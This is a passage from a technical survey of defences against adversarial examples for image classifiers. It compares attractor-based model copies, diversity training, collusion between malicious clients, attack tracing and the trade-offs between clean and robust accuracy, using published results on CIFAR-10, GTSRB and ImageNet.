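A client with a single model doesn't benefit from the other models' votes, on clean images or under attack. This matters especially for ADP, which made the ensembles slightly more accurate on clean images but the individual networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ADP ensemble had an error rate of 6.6%, but its members had error rates between 9.3% and 9.9%. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had an error rate of 29.8%, but its members had error rates between 39.0% and 40.9%, compared with about 36% for ordinary individual networks.

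Comparing gradients is also easier to extend to many models than training on one another's attacks. The cosine term needs only one gradient per image from each model, and comparing two gradients takes little computation. The search in TRS takes more because it looks for the worst point separately for each pair of models. The models still have to train together, or at least be compared with stored copies of earlier ones.

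When each client gets a different model, security depends on how often attacks transfer between individual models, and these transfer rates can rank the methods differently from scores for the ensemble's combined answer. Under attacks from outside at a budget of 0.03, the GAL ensemble had 39.8% accuracy and the ADP ensemble had 0%. But if each of the three models in an ensemble went to a different client, two of the GAL clients would be more exposed to attacks from each other than any two ADP clients would be.

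## Making different copies without retraining, and attackers who combine copies

A provider who trains models against one another, or penalises their similarity, has to train every copy. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the example of the self-driving cars, train a single classifier and then edit its output differently for each buyer. They call this parameter rewriting, although their edits leave the original network's weights as they are. The copy for buyer i gives the scores

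$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x) + R_i(x)}{\lVert M(x) + R_i(x)\rVert_1}$$

where $M(x)$ is the original's list of class scores and $R_i(x)$ is a list that depends on a secret random seed for that buyer. The division scales the scores to add up to 1 and does not change which class comes out on top.

The method requires that buyers can only query their copies, because anyone who could read a copy's parameters would find the whole original model inside. Clients in federated learning can read the parameters, so this defence does not suit the setting for which ARMOR was designed. Each query returns only the most likely class, which limits buyers to what are known as hard-label attacks. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker about a million queries on their own copy but only one or a few images on the victim's. The attacker may know how the seller makes the copies, but not the training data or the seeds.

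### Attractors

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, introduced attractors to protect a single model. An attractor is a point $x_0$ that draws in an attacker's search from all around it. At every nearby image $x$, the gradient of the function $\mathcal{L}$ that the attacker follows points almost straight at $x_0$:

$$\cos\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x),\; x_0 - x\bigr) \ge 1 - \mu$$

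To scatter many such points over the space of images, they add the output of a watermark decoder, a program that measures how strongly an image matches a hidden message. Each class has its own message. An attack meant to lower the score for "stop sign" mostly lowers the match with the stop-sign message. The same change to the image has little effect on another buyer's copy, because its stop-sign message is different.

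The better of the two decoders that Zhang and colleagues tried uses quantization index modulation (QIM). It multiplies the image by several secret patterns to get numbers $y_h$, then adds up how far each number is from the nearest point on a regular grid with spacing δ:

$$e = \sum_h \alpha_h \left|\, y_h + \tfrac{\delta}{2} - \delta\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\tfrac{y_h}{\delta} + \tfrac12\right)\right|$$

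The weights $\alpha_h$ are the same for all buyers. Each term zigzags as $y_h$ grows, which makes the bumps steep but not high. With δ = 0.1 and a weight of 1, a term rises from 0 to 0.05 and falls back to 0 every time $y_h$ grows by 0.1, so its slope is always 1 or −1. If the original's score for the correct class falls from 1 to 0 as $y_h$ grows by 2, it falls at an average rate of only 0.5. An attacker who follows the steepest slope therefore follows the bumps, although they change the score by no more than 0.05. Measurements on MNIST showed the same pattern, with the decoder producing much smaller outputs than the classifier but much larger gradients.

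### Permutation

The other kind of rewriter, which needs no decoder, takes the original's score for each class and adds a constant α times the score of a partner class. Each copy uses different partners. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attack then has to lower the scores of both the correct class and its partner, and that this effort is wasted on a copy with other partners.

For CIFAR-10, α is 0.8. Suppose the original model gives an altered photograph of a dog the probabilities 0.80 for "dog", 0.19 for "truck" and 0.01 for "cat". In the attacker's copy, the partner of "truck" is "dog" and the partner of "dog" is "cat". The total for "truck" is 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.83 and the total for "dog" is 0.81, so the copy classifies the photograph as "truck". In the victim's copy, the partner of "dog" is "truck" and the partner of "truck" is "cat". The totals are 0.95 for "dog" and 0.20 for "truck",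 so the victim's copy correctly classifies it as "dog".

Ten classes can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, but each class has only ten possible partners, so roughly one victim in ten will share the pairing that a given attack exploits.

### Accuracy and transfer under three hard-label attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5% with QIM attractors and to 94.0% with permutation. On GTSRB, it fell from 95.8% to 95.3% with QIM attractors and to 95.1% with permutation.

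All three attacks need only the predicted class. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. HopSkipJump adds random noise at the boundary to estimate which way to move. GeoDA treats the boundary as locally flat and estimates its orientation. The table gives transfer rates in per cent, averaged over pairs of copies. Identical copies would have a rate of 100%.

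| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | GTSRB: boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training, new seed | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Permutation | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| QIM attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| QIM attractors and new seed | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

In the paper's main example, HopSkipJump on GTSRB, the transfer rate is 0.5% with attractors. For separately trained copies, it is 6.5% in the abstract and 7.0% in the full results. Training the same network again with a new seed therefore stops more than 90% of attacks from transferring, and attractors lower the rate by only another 6 or 6.5 percentage points. Comparing attractors only with identical copies would wrongly credit them with nearly the whole fall from 100%. Permutation does worse than new seeds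 in five of the six tests, and attractors do slightly worse than new seeds in one.

The clearest advantage of making copies without retraining is that it saves computing time and storage. Each separately trained copy took about 3,800 seconds on one graphics processor and 78 megabytes of storage, so 1,000 buyers would need 44 days of training. An attractor copy needs 2 kilobytes for its seed and adds 0.4 milliseconds to an inference time of 3.5 milliseconds. Adversarially disjoint models must also be trained jointly, so the computation they need grows even faster with the number of copies.

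### Why a new seed seems to protect so well

These rates seem to conflict with the results of Li, Gao and Wang and of Kim and colleagues, in which over 90% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacks used. Boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA all search for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, so they stop just beyond its decision boundary. PGD instead keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps.

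*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of attack on two ResNet-18s that differed only in their starting point. The table shows each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool network A. DeepFool, like the hard-label attacks, looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

| Attack on A | L2 size of the change | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
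| None | 0 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| DeepFool | 0.16 | 1.0 | 88.2 |
| FGSM, small budget | 0.99 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| FGSM, larger budget | 3.71 | 4.6 | 22.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.0 | 0.6 | 15.0 |

DeepFool nearly always fools copy A but hardly ever fools copy B, while larger changes fool both. The size of the change does not fully explain this difference, though. On a smaller network, DeepFool changes of size 0.20 left copy B with only 27.3% accuracy.

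A buyer who wants to fool other cars could use HopSkipJump to find the smallest change that fools their own, then keep moving the image in the same direction for as long as the stickers remain inconspicuous. The published transfer rates do not include this attack, so they don't show that either attractors or new seeds would stop it.

### The original model's weaknesses remain

Attractors mislead the attacker's search, but every copy still contains the original model. Let $r$ be the largest change any buyer's rewriter can make to the gap between two classes' scores. If the original scores the correct class more than $r$ above every other class, every copy is right, which is how the seller keeps clean accuracy high. But if the original scores a wrong class more than $r$ above the correct one, every copy is wrong too. Suppose $r$ is 0.3 and the original gives an altered stop sign 0.7 for "speed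 limit" and 0.2 for "stop". The gap is 0.5, so no rewriter can raise "stop" above "speed limit".

The same reasoning applies to permutation. With α = 0.8, partners can offset at most four-fifths of the leading class's score, so if the original gives a wrong class more than five times the probability of the correct one, every copy misclassifies the image, whatever its pairings.

An attacker who obtains the original can therefore craft one image that fools every buyer's copy. With access to the parameters, the attacker can easily do this by deleting the decoder and running PGD on what is left. Zhang, Chang and Lee acknowledge this and suggest hiding the join between the decoder and the original. They trained one network to recognise both the ordinary classes and the watermarks, then merged its two final layers into one. They expect that an attacker could not undo the merge, but they also name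 the join as a potential weakness. Making such copies would require retraining, which editing was meant to avoid.

A buyer who can only query their copy might still approximate the original by labelling many ordinary images with the copy's answers and training a surrogate on them. Since the copy agrees with the original on almost all ordinary images, the surrogate would probably learn the original's behaviour and few of the bumps. Zhang, Chang and Lee concede that attractors are arguably vulnerable to transfer attacks and propose adding adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues did not test their copies against such a surrogate.

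Results for single models also suggest that the weaknesses remain. On MNIST, attractors cut the success rate of PGD from 100% to 6.9%. On CIFAR-10 they cut it only to 94.6%, and a momentum attack still succeeded every time, probably because momentum partly averages out the bumps. The 2020 defence made up for this with a detector, which the version for buyers lacks. The detector flagged images suspiciously close to an attractor and caught 91.7% of the successful momentum attacks.

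Zhang, Chang and Lee argue that attractors are not gradient obfuscation, because the model still has smooth gradients that an attacker can compute. But those gradients lead to a bump when they might otherwise have led to the original model's boundary, so a failed search is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. In a later measurement, the gradients of two QIM copies had an average cosine close to 0, which is less reassuring than it seems for the same reason. *TRS* showed that perpendicular gradients limit transfer only if they change slowly from one image to the next, and attractors work by making them change fast.

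### Why colluders do better

Several malicious buyers, or one buyer using several names, can look for an image that fools all their copies. Such an image is more likely to fool another copy too. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate perturbations. Ten exploit a weakness of the original and fool every copy. The other 990 exploit bumps, and each fools a random tenth of the copies.

| Copies the attacker holds | Candidates that fool all of them | Share of these that fool a victim |
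|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 18% |
| 2 | 20 | 55% |
| 3 | 11 | 92% |

Each extra copy weeds out perturbations that depend on bumps and leaves those that depend on the original. In general, if a perturbation fools a share $q$ of all copies, and $q$ varies between perturbations, then one that fools $n$ randomly chosen copies fools the next with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^{\,n+1}]}{\mathbb{E}[q^{\,n}]}$$

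This never falls as $n$ grows, and it rises whenever $q$ varies, as it did in ARMOR's experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger form of collusion, in which the attackers average their copies' scores, run DeepFool on the average, and keep only the images that also fool each copy individually. Averaging 16 copies shrinks independent bumps to about a quarter of their size. This attack makes better use of several models than the one on pFedDef, which averaged finished perturbations. DeepFool needs gradients, so the test assumes that the colluders have reconstructed their copies' parameters.

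The attack worked more often with every added copy, whether or not the separately trained models had QIM attractors. With attractors, the success rate rose gradually and roughly linearly, and stayed below the level for separate training alone. Zhang and colleagues consider the defence adequate for a reasonably large number of colluders. However, the follow-up paper points out that a success rate that keeps rising linearly eventually reaches 100%.

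### Adaptive attractors

Using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, measured how much of the fall in the correct class's score during a successful attack on a copy was due to the original model and how much to the attractors. Most attacks worked almost entirely through one or the other. The attractors' part shrank when the attackers combined eight copies instead of using one.

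They also simulated collusion with a simple model. Copy i is vulnerable to an attack if

$$\eta\, O + (1-\eta)\, R_i > t$$

where $O$ is a random number shared by all copies, $R_i$ is one specific to copy i, and η sets how much the copies have in common. They read the simulated success rate as levelling off below 20% and took this as a sign that a better rewriter could hold colluders at a constant level. The formula for $q$ contradicts this reading. A large enough $O$ makes an attack work on nearly every copy, so the success rate in this model must approach 100% as colluders are added. The simulation had trouble finding any attack that worked on more than 17 copies, which is too few to show the limit.

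Their new rewriter multiplies the attractors' output by a weight that depends on the gap between the original's top two scores. The weight follows a U-shaped curve:

- When the gap is below 0.2, the weight is as large as it can be without costing more than 0.5% accuracy on such images.
- For middling gaps, it is just above zero.
- For large gaps, it is almost large enough to overturn the original's answer, but never quite.

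If the top two scores are 0.95 and 0.03 and the attractors' outputs range over 0.5, the weight is just under (0.95 − 0.03)/0.5 = 1.84. This makes the bumps very steep without changing the top class. The bumps also change size as the attack alters the image, so its search may loop without making progress.

Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on GTSRB. With changes limited to an L2 size of 1.0, HopSkipJump fooled the attacker's own copy on 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 97.5% with fixed attractors. The transfer rate stayed at 2.5% for HopSkipJump and fell from 9.2% to 4.3% for GeoDA. The DeepFool collusion attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. A collusion version of the boundary attack, which requires every colluding copy to misclassify the image at each step, could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB. Its success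 rate rose slowly, and Zhang, Fang and Chang could not tell whether it would level off.

The 15% limit may be due more to DeepFool than to the copies. DeepFool stops just after the image crosses the decision boundary of the averaged copies. There the original's top two scores are close together, and adaptive copies differ from one another most. Colluders could change the image further, until the original scores the wrong class far above the right one. Every adaptive copy would then give the same wrong answer as the original, by design. Zhang, Fang and Chang did not test this attack. It would need no new technique, because the average of many copies approximates the original well.

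### Tracing an attack to a copy

If each buyer has a distinct copy, an adversarial example may also reveal whose copy the attacker used. In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give each copy a "tracer", a small network that reacts strongly to slight noise, and add its output to the classifier's. The copies share one tracer but assign its outputs to the classes in different orders. Attacks tend to exploit the tracer because it is easier to fool than the classifier. An investigator runs the altered image through every copy's tracer and picks the copy whose tracer scores the wrong class highest relative to the probable right one.

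With five ResNet-18 copies on CIFAR-10, this method identified the right copy for between 95.9% and 98.0% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, compared with 20% for guessing. Examples that transfer to other copies matter most because they harm other buyers, and they can be harder to trace. Of 1,000 HopSkipJump examples, 108 transferred, and the method traced 75% of those. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, pursue the same goal by giving each customer's copy its own random mask as a watermark. Shumailov and colleagues give each copy a secret key that determines which internal activations should never occur on ordinary images, and report that they can typically trace the attacks they detect to a device.

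Collusion makes attacks harder to trace and more likely to transfer because the colluders' images depend less on the peculiarities of any one copy. When two buyers attacked both their copies together, the accuracy of Fang and colleagues' method fell from 98.0% to 50.0%. Training a different base classifier for each copy restored it to 97.5%, but this requires a training run for every buyer.

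## What diversity costs in clean and robust accuracy

Making models differ usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. In papers, "robust" often refers to two different measures. White-box accuracy is a model's accuracy on attacks crafted on that same model, and transfer accuracy is its accuracy on attacks crafted on another model.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's eight disjoint models kept about 90% accuracy on transferred PGD attacks even though their white-box accuracy was zero.

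If two linear classifiers have perpendicular weights, an attack on one doesn't change the other's margin, but only a larger margin protects either classifier against an attack on itself.

The published tables for ARMOR and pFedDef cover clean accuracy and attacks from other clients, but not white-box accuracy. They therefore don't show how much protection a client would keep if an attacker obtained that client's own model.

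### Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, quote a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues about data like those in Tramèr and Boneh's example, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, and the attacker's L∞ budget is large enough to reverse the weak ones. The theorem states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy under white-box attack of at most

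$$\frac{\delta\,p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The classifier gets only 1% of inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of the 5% where the strong feature is wrong. If an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses its weak features, the result looks exactly like an input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore misclassifies at least four-fifths of these altered inputs, and its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so on these data, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

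Deng and Mu also give a geometric reason. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which makes it harder for a model to separate similar images from different classes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of defended models with that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the 98 models defended against an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels had an average clean accuracy of 87.5% and an average robust accuracy of 53.4%. The undefended networks were 7.6 percentage points more accurate on clean images. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 points on ImageNet with half the budget. For many CIFAR models, Bunzel had to estimate the undefended accuracy from a related design. With only exact matches, the gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10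 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

These averages give a rough estimate of when adversarial training is worthwhile. An undefended CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 4.9% of ordinary images and practically every attacked image. A defended model misclassifies 12.5% of ordinary images and 46.6% of attacked images. If every error does the same harm, the defended model is better only when attackers alter more than about 12% of all inputs. With fewer attacks, it is better only if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

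Diverse models that are not individually robust avoid much of this loss of accuracy because they can keep using fragile features, as long as they don't all use the same ones.

### The best single model

A provider considering diverse models should compare them with the best single model it could give to every client. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large image network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, and its robust accuracy is 73.71% under attacks on the model itself with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first.

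A modified version called MeanSparse reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust model. But RobustBench ranks it second, because a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

The eight disjoint models come close to the WideResNet in clean accuracy, with 93.5%. If attacker and victim each draw one of the eight at random, the victim's average accuracy is 78.7%, compared with 73.7% for the WideResNet. However, the 78.7% was measured against 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than the AutoAttack used for the WideResNet, and a user with the attacker's model has no protection. The WideResNet was also trained with far more resources, including 300 million synthetic images on top of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Diverse models might also improve with that much data, but the provider would have to train several.

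### An example with 100 clients

Suppose 100 clients share a model with a robust accuracy of 55%, and one client is malicious. The attacker succeeds on 45% of images, and each success fools all 99 other clients. If the clients instead have different models with no robustness, the attacker can fool their own model with almost every image. With a transfer rate of 20%, each of these attacks fools about 20 other clients.

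If $r$ is the robust accuracy of the attacker's own copy and $t$ is the transfer rate, the average number of other clients fooled per image is

$$99\,(1-r)\,t$$

This is 99 × 0.45 × 1 = 44.6 for the shared model and 99 × 1 × 0.2 = 19.8 for the different models. The different models are better on average as long as the transfer rate stays below 45%. If every client could have a model as robust as the WideResNet, the transfer rate would have to stay below about 26%. At ARMOR's transfer rate of about 35% on CIFAR-10, different models would do better than the shared model with 55% robust accuracy but worse than a shared WideResNet, although ARMOR's clients trained under much harder conditions.

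The worst case depends on how the transfers are distributed. At one extreme, each altered image has a separate 20% chance of fooling each of the 99 other clients, so it rarely fools fewer than 12 or more than 28 of them. At the other extreme, one image in five fools every client and the rest fool only the attacker's own copy. ARMOR's measurements fell between these extremes. The table shows how many of the other clients an attack fools on average.

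| What the attacker does | Shared model | Different models, separate chances | Different models, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a random image | 44.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Chooses an image that fools their own copy | 99 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Chooses the image, out of 100, that fools the most clients | 99 | about 30 | 99 |

With a shared model, an attacker who may choose the image can test images on their own copy and discard the failures, so the 55% robust accuracy only makes them try two or three images. With different models, the attacker can't tell from success on their own copy whether an image will fool the others. To find the most damaging images, they need good surrogates for the other clients' models, and how much those surrogates help depends on whether the same images fool many clients.

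Giving clients different models helps an attacker who must use one particular image, such as a photograph of a certain stop sign. The shared model protects all clients on 55% of images, while the different models leave some clients exposed on nearly every image.

Giving each client a different model also makes repeated attacks on one victim easier to notice. An attacker who has the same model as the victim can test images on their own copy and send a single one that is certain to work. If the models differ and each image independently has a 20% chance of working, the attacker would have to send ten images for an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and the victim might notice any of the failures.

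Making each model somewhat robust helps less against an attacker who can choose which image to use. Suppose adversarial training raises $r$ from 0 to 0.5, but also makes the models more alike and raises the transfer rate from 20% to 40%. A random image still fools 19.8 other clients on average. But an attacker who tests images on their own copy and discards the half that fail now fools an average of 39.6 other clients with each remaining image, twice as many as before.

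### Robustness and diversity compete for capacity

Diversity training can lower clean accuracy even without adversarial training. Yang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget used to craft DVERGE's training images. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the combined answer of eight small CIFAR-10 networks. The transferred attacks came from undefended ensembles and had an L∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels.

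| Training | Clean | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE, training budget 0.03 | 91.3 | 42.8 |
| DVERGE, training budget 0.05 | 91.1 | 63.6 |
| DVERGE, training budget 0.07 | 89.2 | 71.3 |

A larger training budget removes more of the fragile features that the networks share, and the features they learn instead only partly make up for the loss. Going from the smallest to the largest training budget lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under transferred attacks by 28.5 points.

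Adversarial training competes with DVERGE for a network's limited capacity, since the more robust features a network learns, the less room it has for varied fragile ones. To combine the two methods, Yang and colleagues trained each model $f_i$ to minimise

$$\lambda \sum_{j\neq i} L_{f_i}(x'_j,\, y_s) \;+\; \max_{\delta\in S} L_{f_i}(x_s+\delta,\, y_s)$$

The sum is the DVERGE loss on images crafted on the other models, the second term is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets the balance between them. The next table compares this combination with adversarial training alone. The figures are again percentages for the whole ensemble.

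| Models | Training | Clean | Transferred, budget 0.03 | White-box, budget 0.01 | White-box, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Adversarial | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| 3 | Combined | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 44.1 |
| 8 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| 8 | Combined | 85.0 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 40.8 |

Combined training is slightly more accurate than adversarial training alone at the smaller white-box budget, but less accurate at the larger one. It is also less accurate against large transferred attacks. At a budget of 0.07, eight models with combined training kept 57.9% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for adversarial training alone.

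Adding models shifts the balance between diversity and adversarial training even when λ stays the same. With three models, the DVERGE sum has two terms for each adversarial training term, and with eight it has seven. Larger sets therefore give diversity more weight, which explains why the combined set of eight has higher clean accuracy than the set of three but lower white-box accuracy at the larger budget. Halving λ for eight models lowered clean accuracy and improved robustness against large attacks. A provider with 100 models would have to reduce λ sharply to keep the same balance.

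The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Yang and colleagues crafted the training attacks on the whole ensemble when they used adversarial training alone, but on each model separately when they used the combination, because that was what worked best in each case. The white-box figures are for attacks on the ensemble's combined answer, so they don't measure how robust each model would be if a client used it alone.

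### Choosing which model learns from which attack

Deng and Mu tried to improve existing diverse ensembles with a method called interactive global adversarial training (iGAT). It crafts adversarial examples on the whole ensemble, then assigns each example to one model for training. The models that give the correct class the highest probability are the most likely to receive it. If a model ranks $k$-th out of N by this measure, its chance is

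$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N-1}$$

With eight models, the best one receives the example 50.2% of the time, the next best 25.1%, and the worst 0.4%. When the ensemble's answer is wrong, an extra penalty discourages any model from being very confident in a wrong class.

Deng and Mu applied iGAT to ensembles of eight ResNet-20 networks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, iGAT raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4% and its clean accuracy from 82.1% to 85.0%. DVERGE gained only 0.3 points under AutoAttack and 0.4 points on clean images. Before iGAT, both ensembles scored much higher than ADP and DVERGE alone did in earlier tests, so they had presumably already had some adversarial training. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 17%" is the relative gain in ADP's accuracy under PGD, which rose from 39.6% to 46.3%.

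With ADP on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 42.6% when adversarial examples went to random models and 41.3% when the weakest models were the most likely to receive them. This is some of the best evidence that it matters which adversarial examples each model trains on, at least for an ensemble. But iGAT deliberately gives each model little training on the attacks it handles worst, and a client with only one of the models would have no better one to correct its mistakes.

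### One model for attacks from outside

Diverse models are unnecessary if attackers cannot get a copy of the model. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who crafts attacks on publicly available models and can neither train a surrogate nor query the victim many times. Their defence is to train a single model on PGD attacks generated from a few frozen public models, as in ensemble adversarial training.

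For CIFAR-10, they used four public models: an ordinary one, one trained on L∞ attacks, one trained on L2 attacks, and one trained to cope with image corruptions. They then tested the defended model with 264 transferred attacks, made by combining 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the last column shows accuracy under the most successful of these attacks.

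| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | None | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

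On CIFAR-10, PubDef lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 11 points for adversarial training, and it resists transferred attacks much better. On CIFAR-100, it lowers clean accuracy more, from 81.5% to 76.2%.

PubDef gives up little accuracy, but it protects against only a narrow range of attacks. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%, and an attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against query attacks, raises PubDef's accuracy under that attack to 79.8% but lowers its clean accuracy to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend PubDef only where the provider can keep the parameters secret, so it doesn't suit a federated system in which every client can read them.

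They also trained four specialised models, each on attacks from a different public model. When the defender picks one of the four at random and the attacker picks a public model at random, both using the best possible probabilities, average accuracy is 73.0%. A single model trained on all four attacks had an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack. Against a known set of outside attacks, a single model trained on all of them is therefore better than a random choice among specialised models. Specialisation can help only when the attacker's surrogate is one of the provider's own copies, because then changing the copy also changes the attack.

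PubDef's results also suggest that resistance to a few surrogates can extend to many others. The CIFAR-10 model trained on four of the 264 attacks, yet its accuracy under the worst unseen attack was only 1.7 points lower than under the worst attack it had trained on. Training on attacks from 8, 12 or 24 public models raised robustness by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. This is some evidence that a large pool of models would not need training on every pair, but the public models, unlike the copies in a diverse pool, were not trained to have different weaknesses. Variety among the surrogates still mattered, since accuracy fell by 28.5% without the L2-trained model and by 31.7% without the corruption-trained one.

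### Learning rates that help against one attack and hurt against another

Even ordinary training settings affect robustness to transfer attacks and robustness to query attacks differently. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models without adversarial examples and varied the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each training step. They used two attacks with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. One transferred adversarial examples from ten ordinary surrogates, and the other queried the victim up to 500 times.

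The table shows accuracy in per cent for a single ResNet-18 and for the combined answer of seven ResNet-18s that each trained on a separate seventh of the data.

| Learning rate | One model: clean | Transfer | Query | Seven models: clean | Transfer | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 89 | 17 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 | 86 | 63 | 41 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 74 | 67 | 29 |
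| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 65 | 61 | 20 |

Lower learning rates generally make a model more robust to transferred attacks and less robust to query-based ones. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness, because a low learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss changes direction quickly from one image to the next. An attack crafted on a smoother surrogate often misses such a model's weaknesses, but an attacker who can query the model needs to change an image only slightly to find one.

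Zimmer and Karame's experiments support this explanation better than their theory does. They adapt the upper bound on transfer from *TRS* and conclude that making the victim less smooth lowers the bound. In the formula, however, a less smooth victim raises the bound unless the models' gradients also become less aligned. They argue that alignment falls, but the formula does not guarantee that it falls enough to offset the loss of smoothness.

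At a learning rate of 0.1, seven models that each trained on the full dataset had a clean accuracy of 96% but a transfer accuracy of 0%. Splitting the data among the models raised transfer accuracy to 63% but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Some of that protection may come from the models' differences from the attacker's surrogates, which were all trained with default settings. A malicious client would have a copy trained in the same way as the victims' models, and Zimmer and Karame did not test attacks from such a copy.

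Zimmer and Karame then searched for combinations of learning rate and other settings that work against both transfer and query attacks. The best compromise for a single model had 87% clean accuracy, 51% accuracy under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. With five models trained on separate parts of the data, the figures were 87%, 62% and 44%. Adversarial training reached 86%, 69% and 68%, so it was better against both attacks with clean accuracy only one point lower, but it took much more computation.

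## How diversity defences were tested and where the tests failed

Researchers usually use a transfer matrix to test whether models fail differently, like the one for Abdelnabi and Fritz's four models. It has a row for each model that images are altered to fool and a column for each model tested on those images. When each client has its own model, a row shows how well one malicious client's attacks work on the others, and a column shows how exposed one client is to the others' attacks.

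### What an average hides

The next table is an invented matrix for four clients. The figures are transfer rates in per cent.

| Attack crafted on | Client A | Client B | Client C | Client D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 100 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Client B | 60 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Client C | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Client D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The twelve off-diagonal cells average 15.8%, better than the 18.9% that ARMOR reached with 50 clients on MNIST. But four in five attacks crafted on A's copy also fool B. The average rate in B's column is 30%, six times the average in D's. In a system of 100 clients where every other pair had a rate of 5%, this one exposed pair would raise the average by only about 0.01 percentage points.

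Real sets of models have such pairs. The five DVERGE models include one, which readers know about only because Yang and colleagues published the whole matrix.

An average that includes the diagonal is also misleading because it depends on the number of clients. If the transfer rate between every two clients is 10%, the average over all cells is 32.5% for four clients and 12.3% for 40. Protection then seems to improve as clients join, although no client is any safer. This may be why ARMOR's published averages fell as the system grew. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) guards against this error with software that stops if the same model appears as both surrogate and victim.

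Some tests craft attacks on only one model. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) crafted eight kinds of attack on one neural network and tried them on 15 classifiers that detect intrusions into computer networks. An adversarially trained ensemble cut the attacks' average success rate from 41% to 3%. That is good evidence that the ensemble resists an outsider who has a similar surrogate, but little evidence that it resists an attacker who owns a copy of it.

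### How a weak attack flatters the matrix

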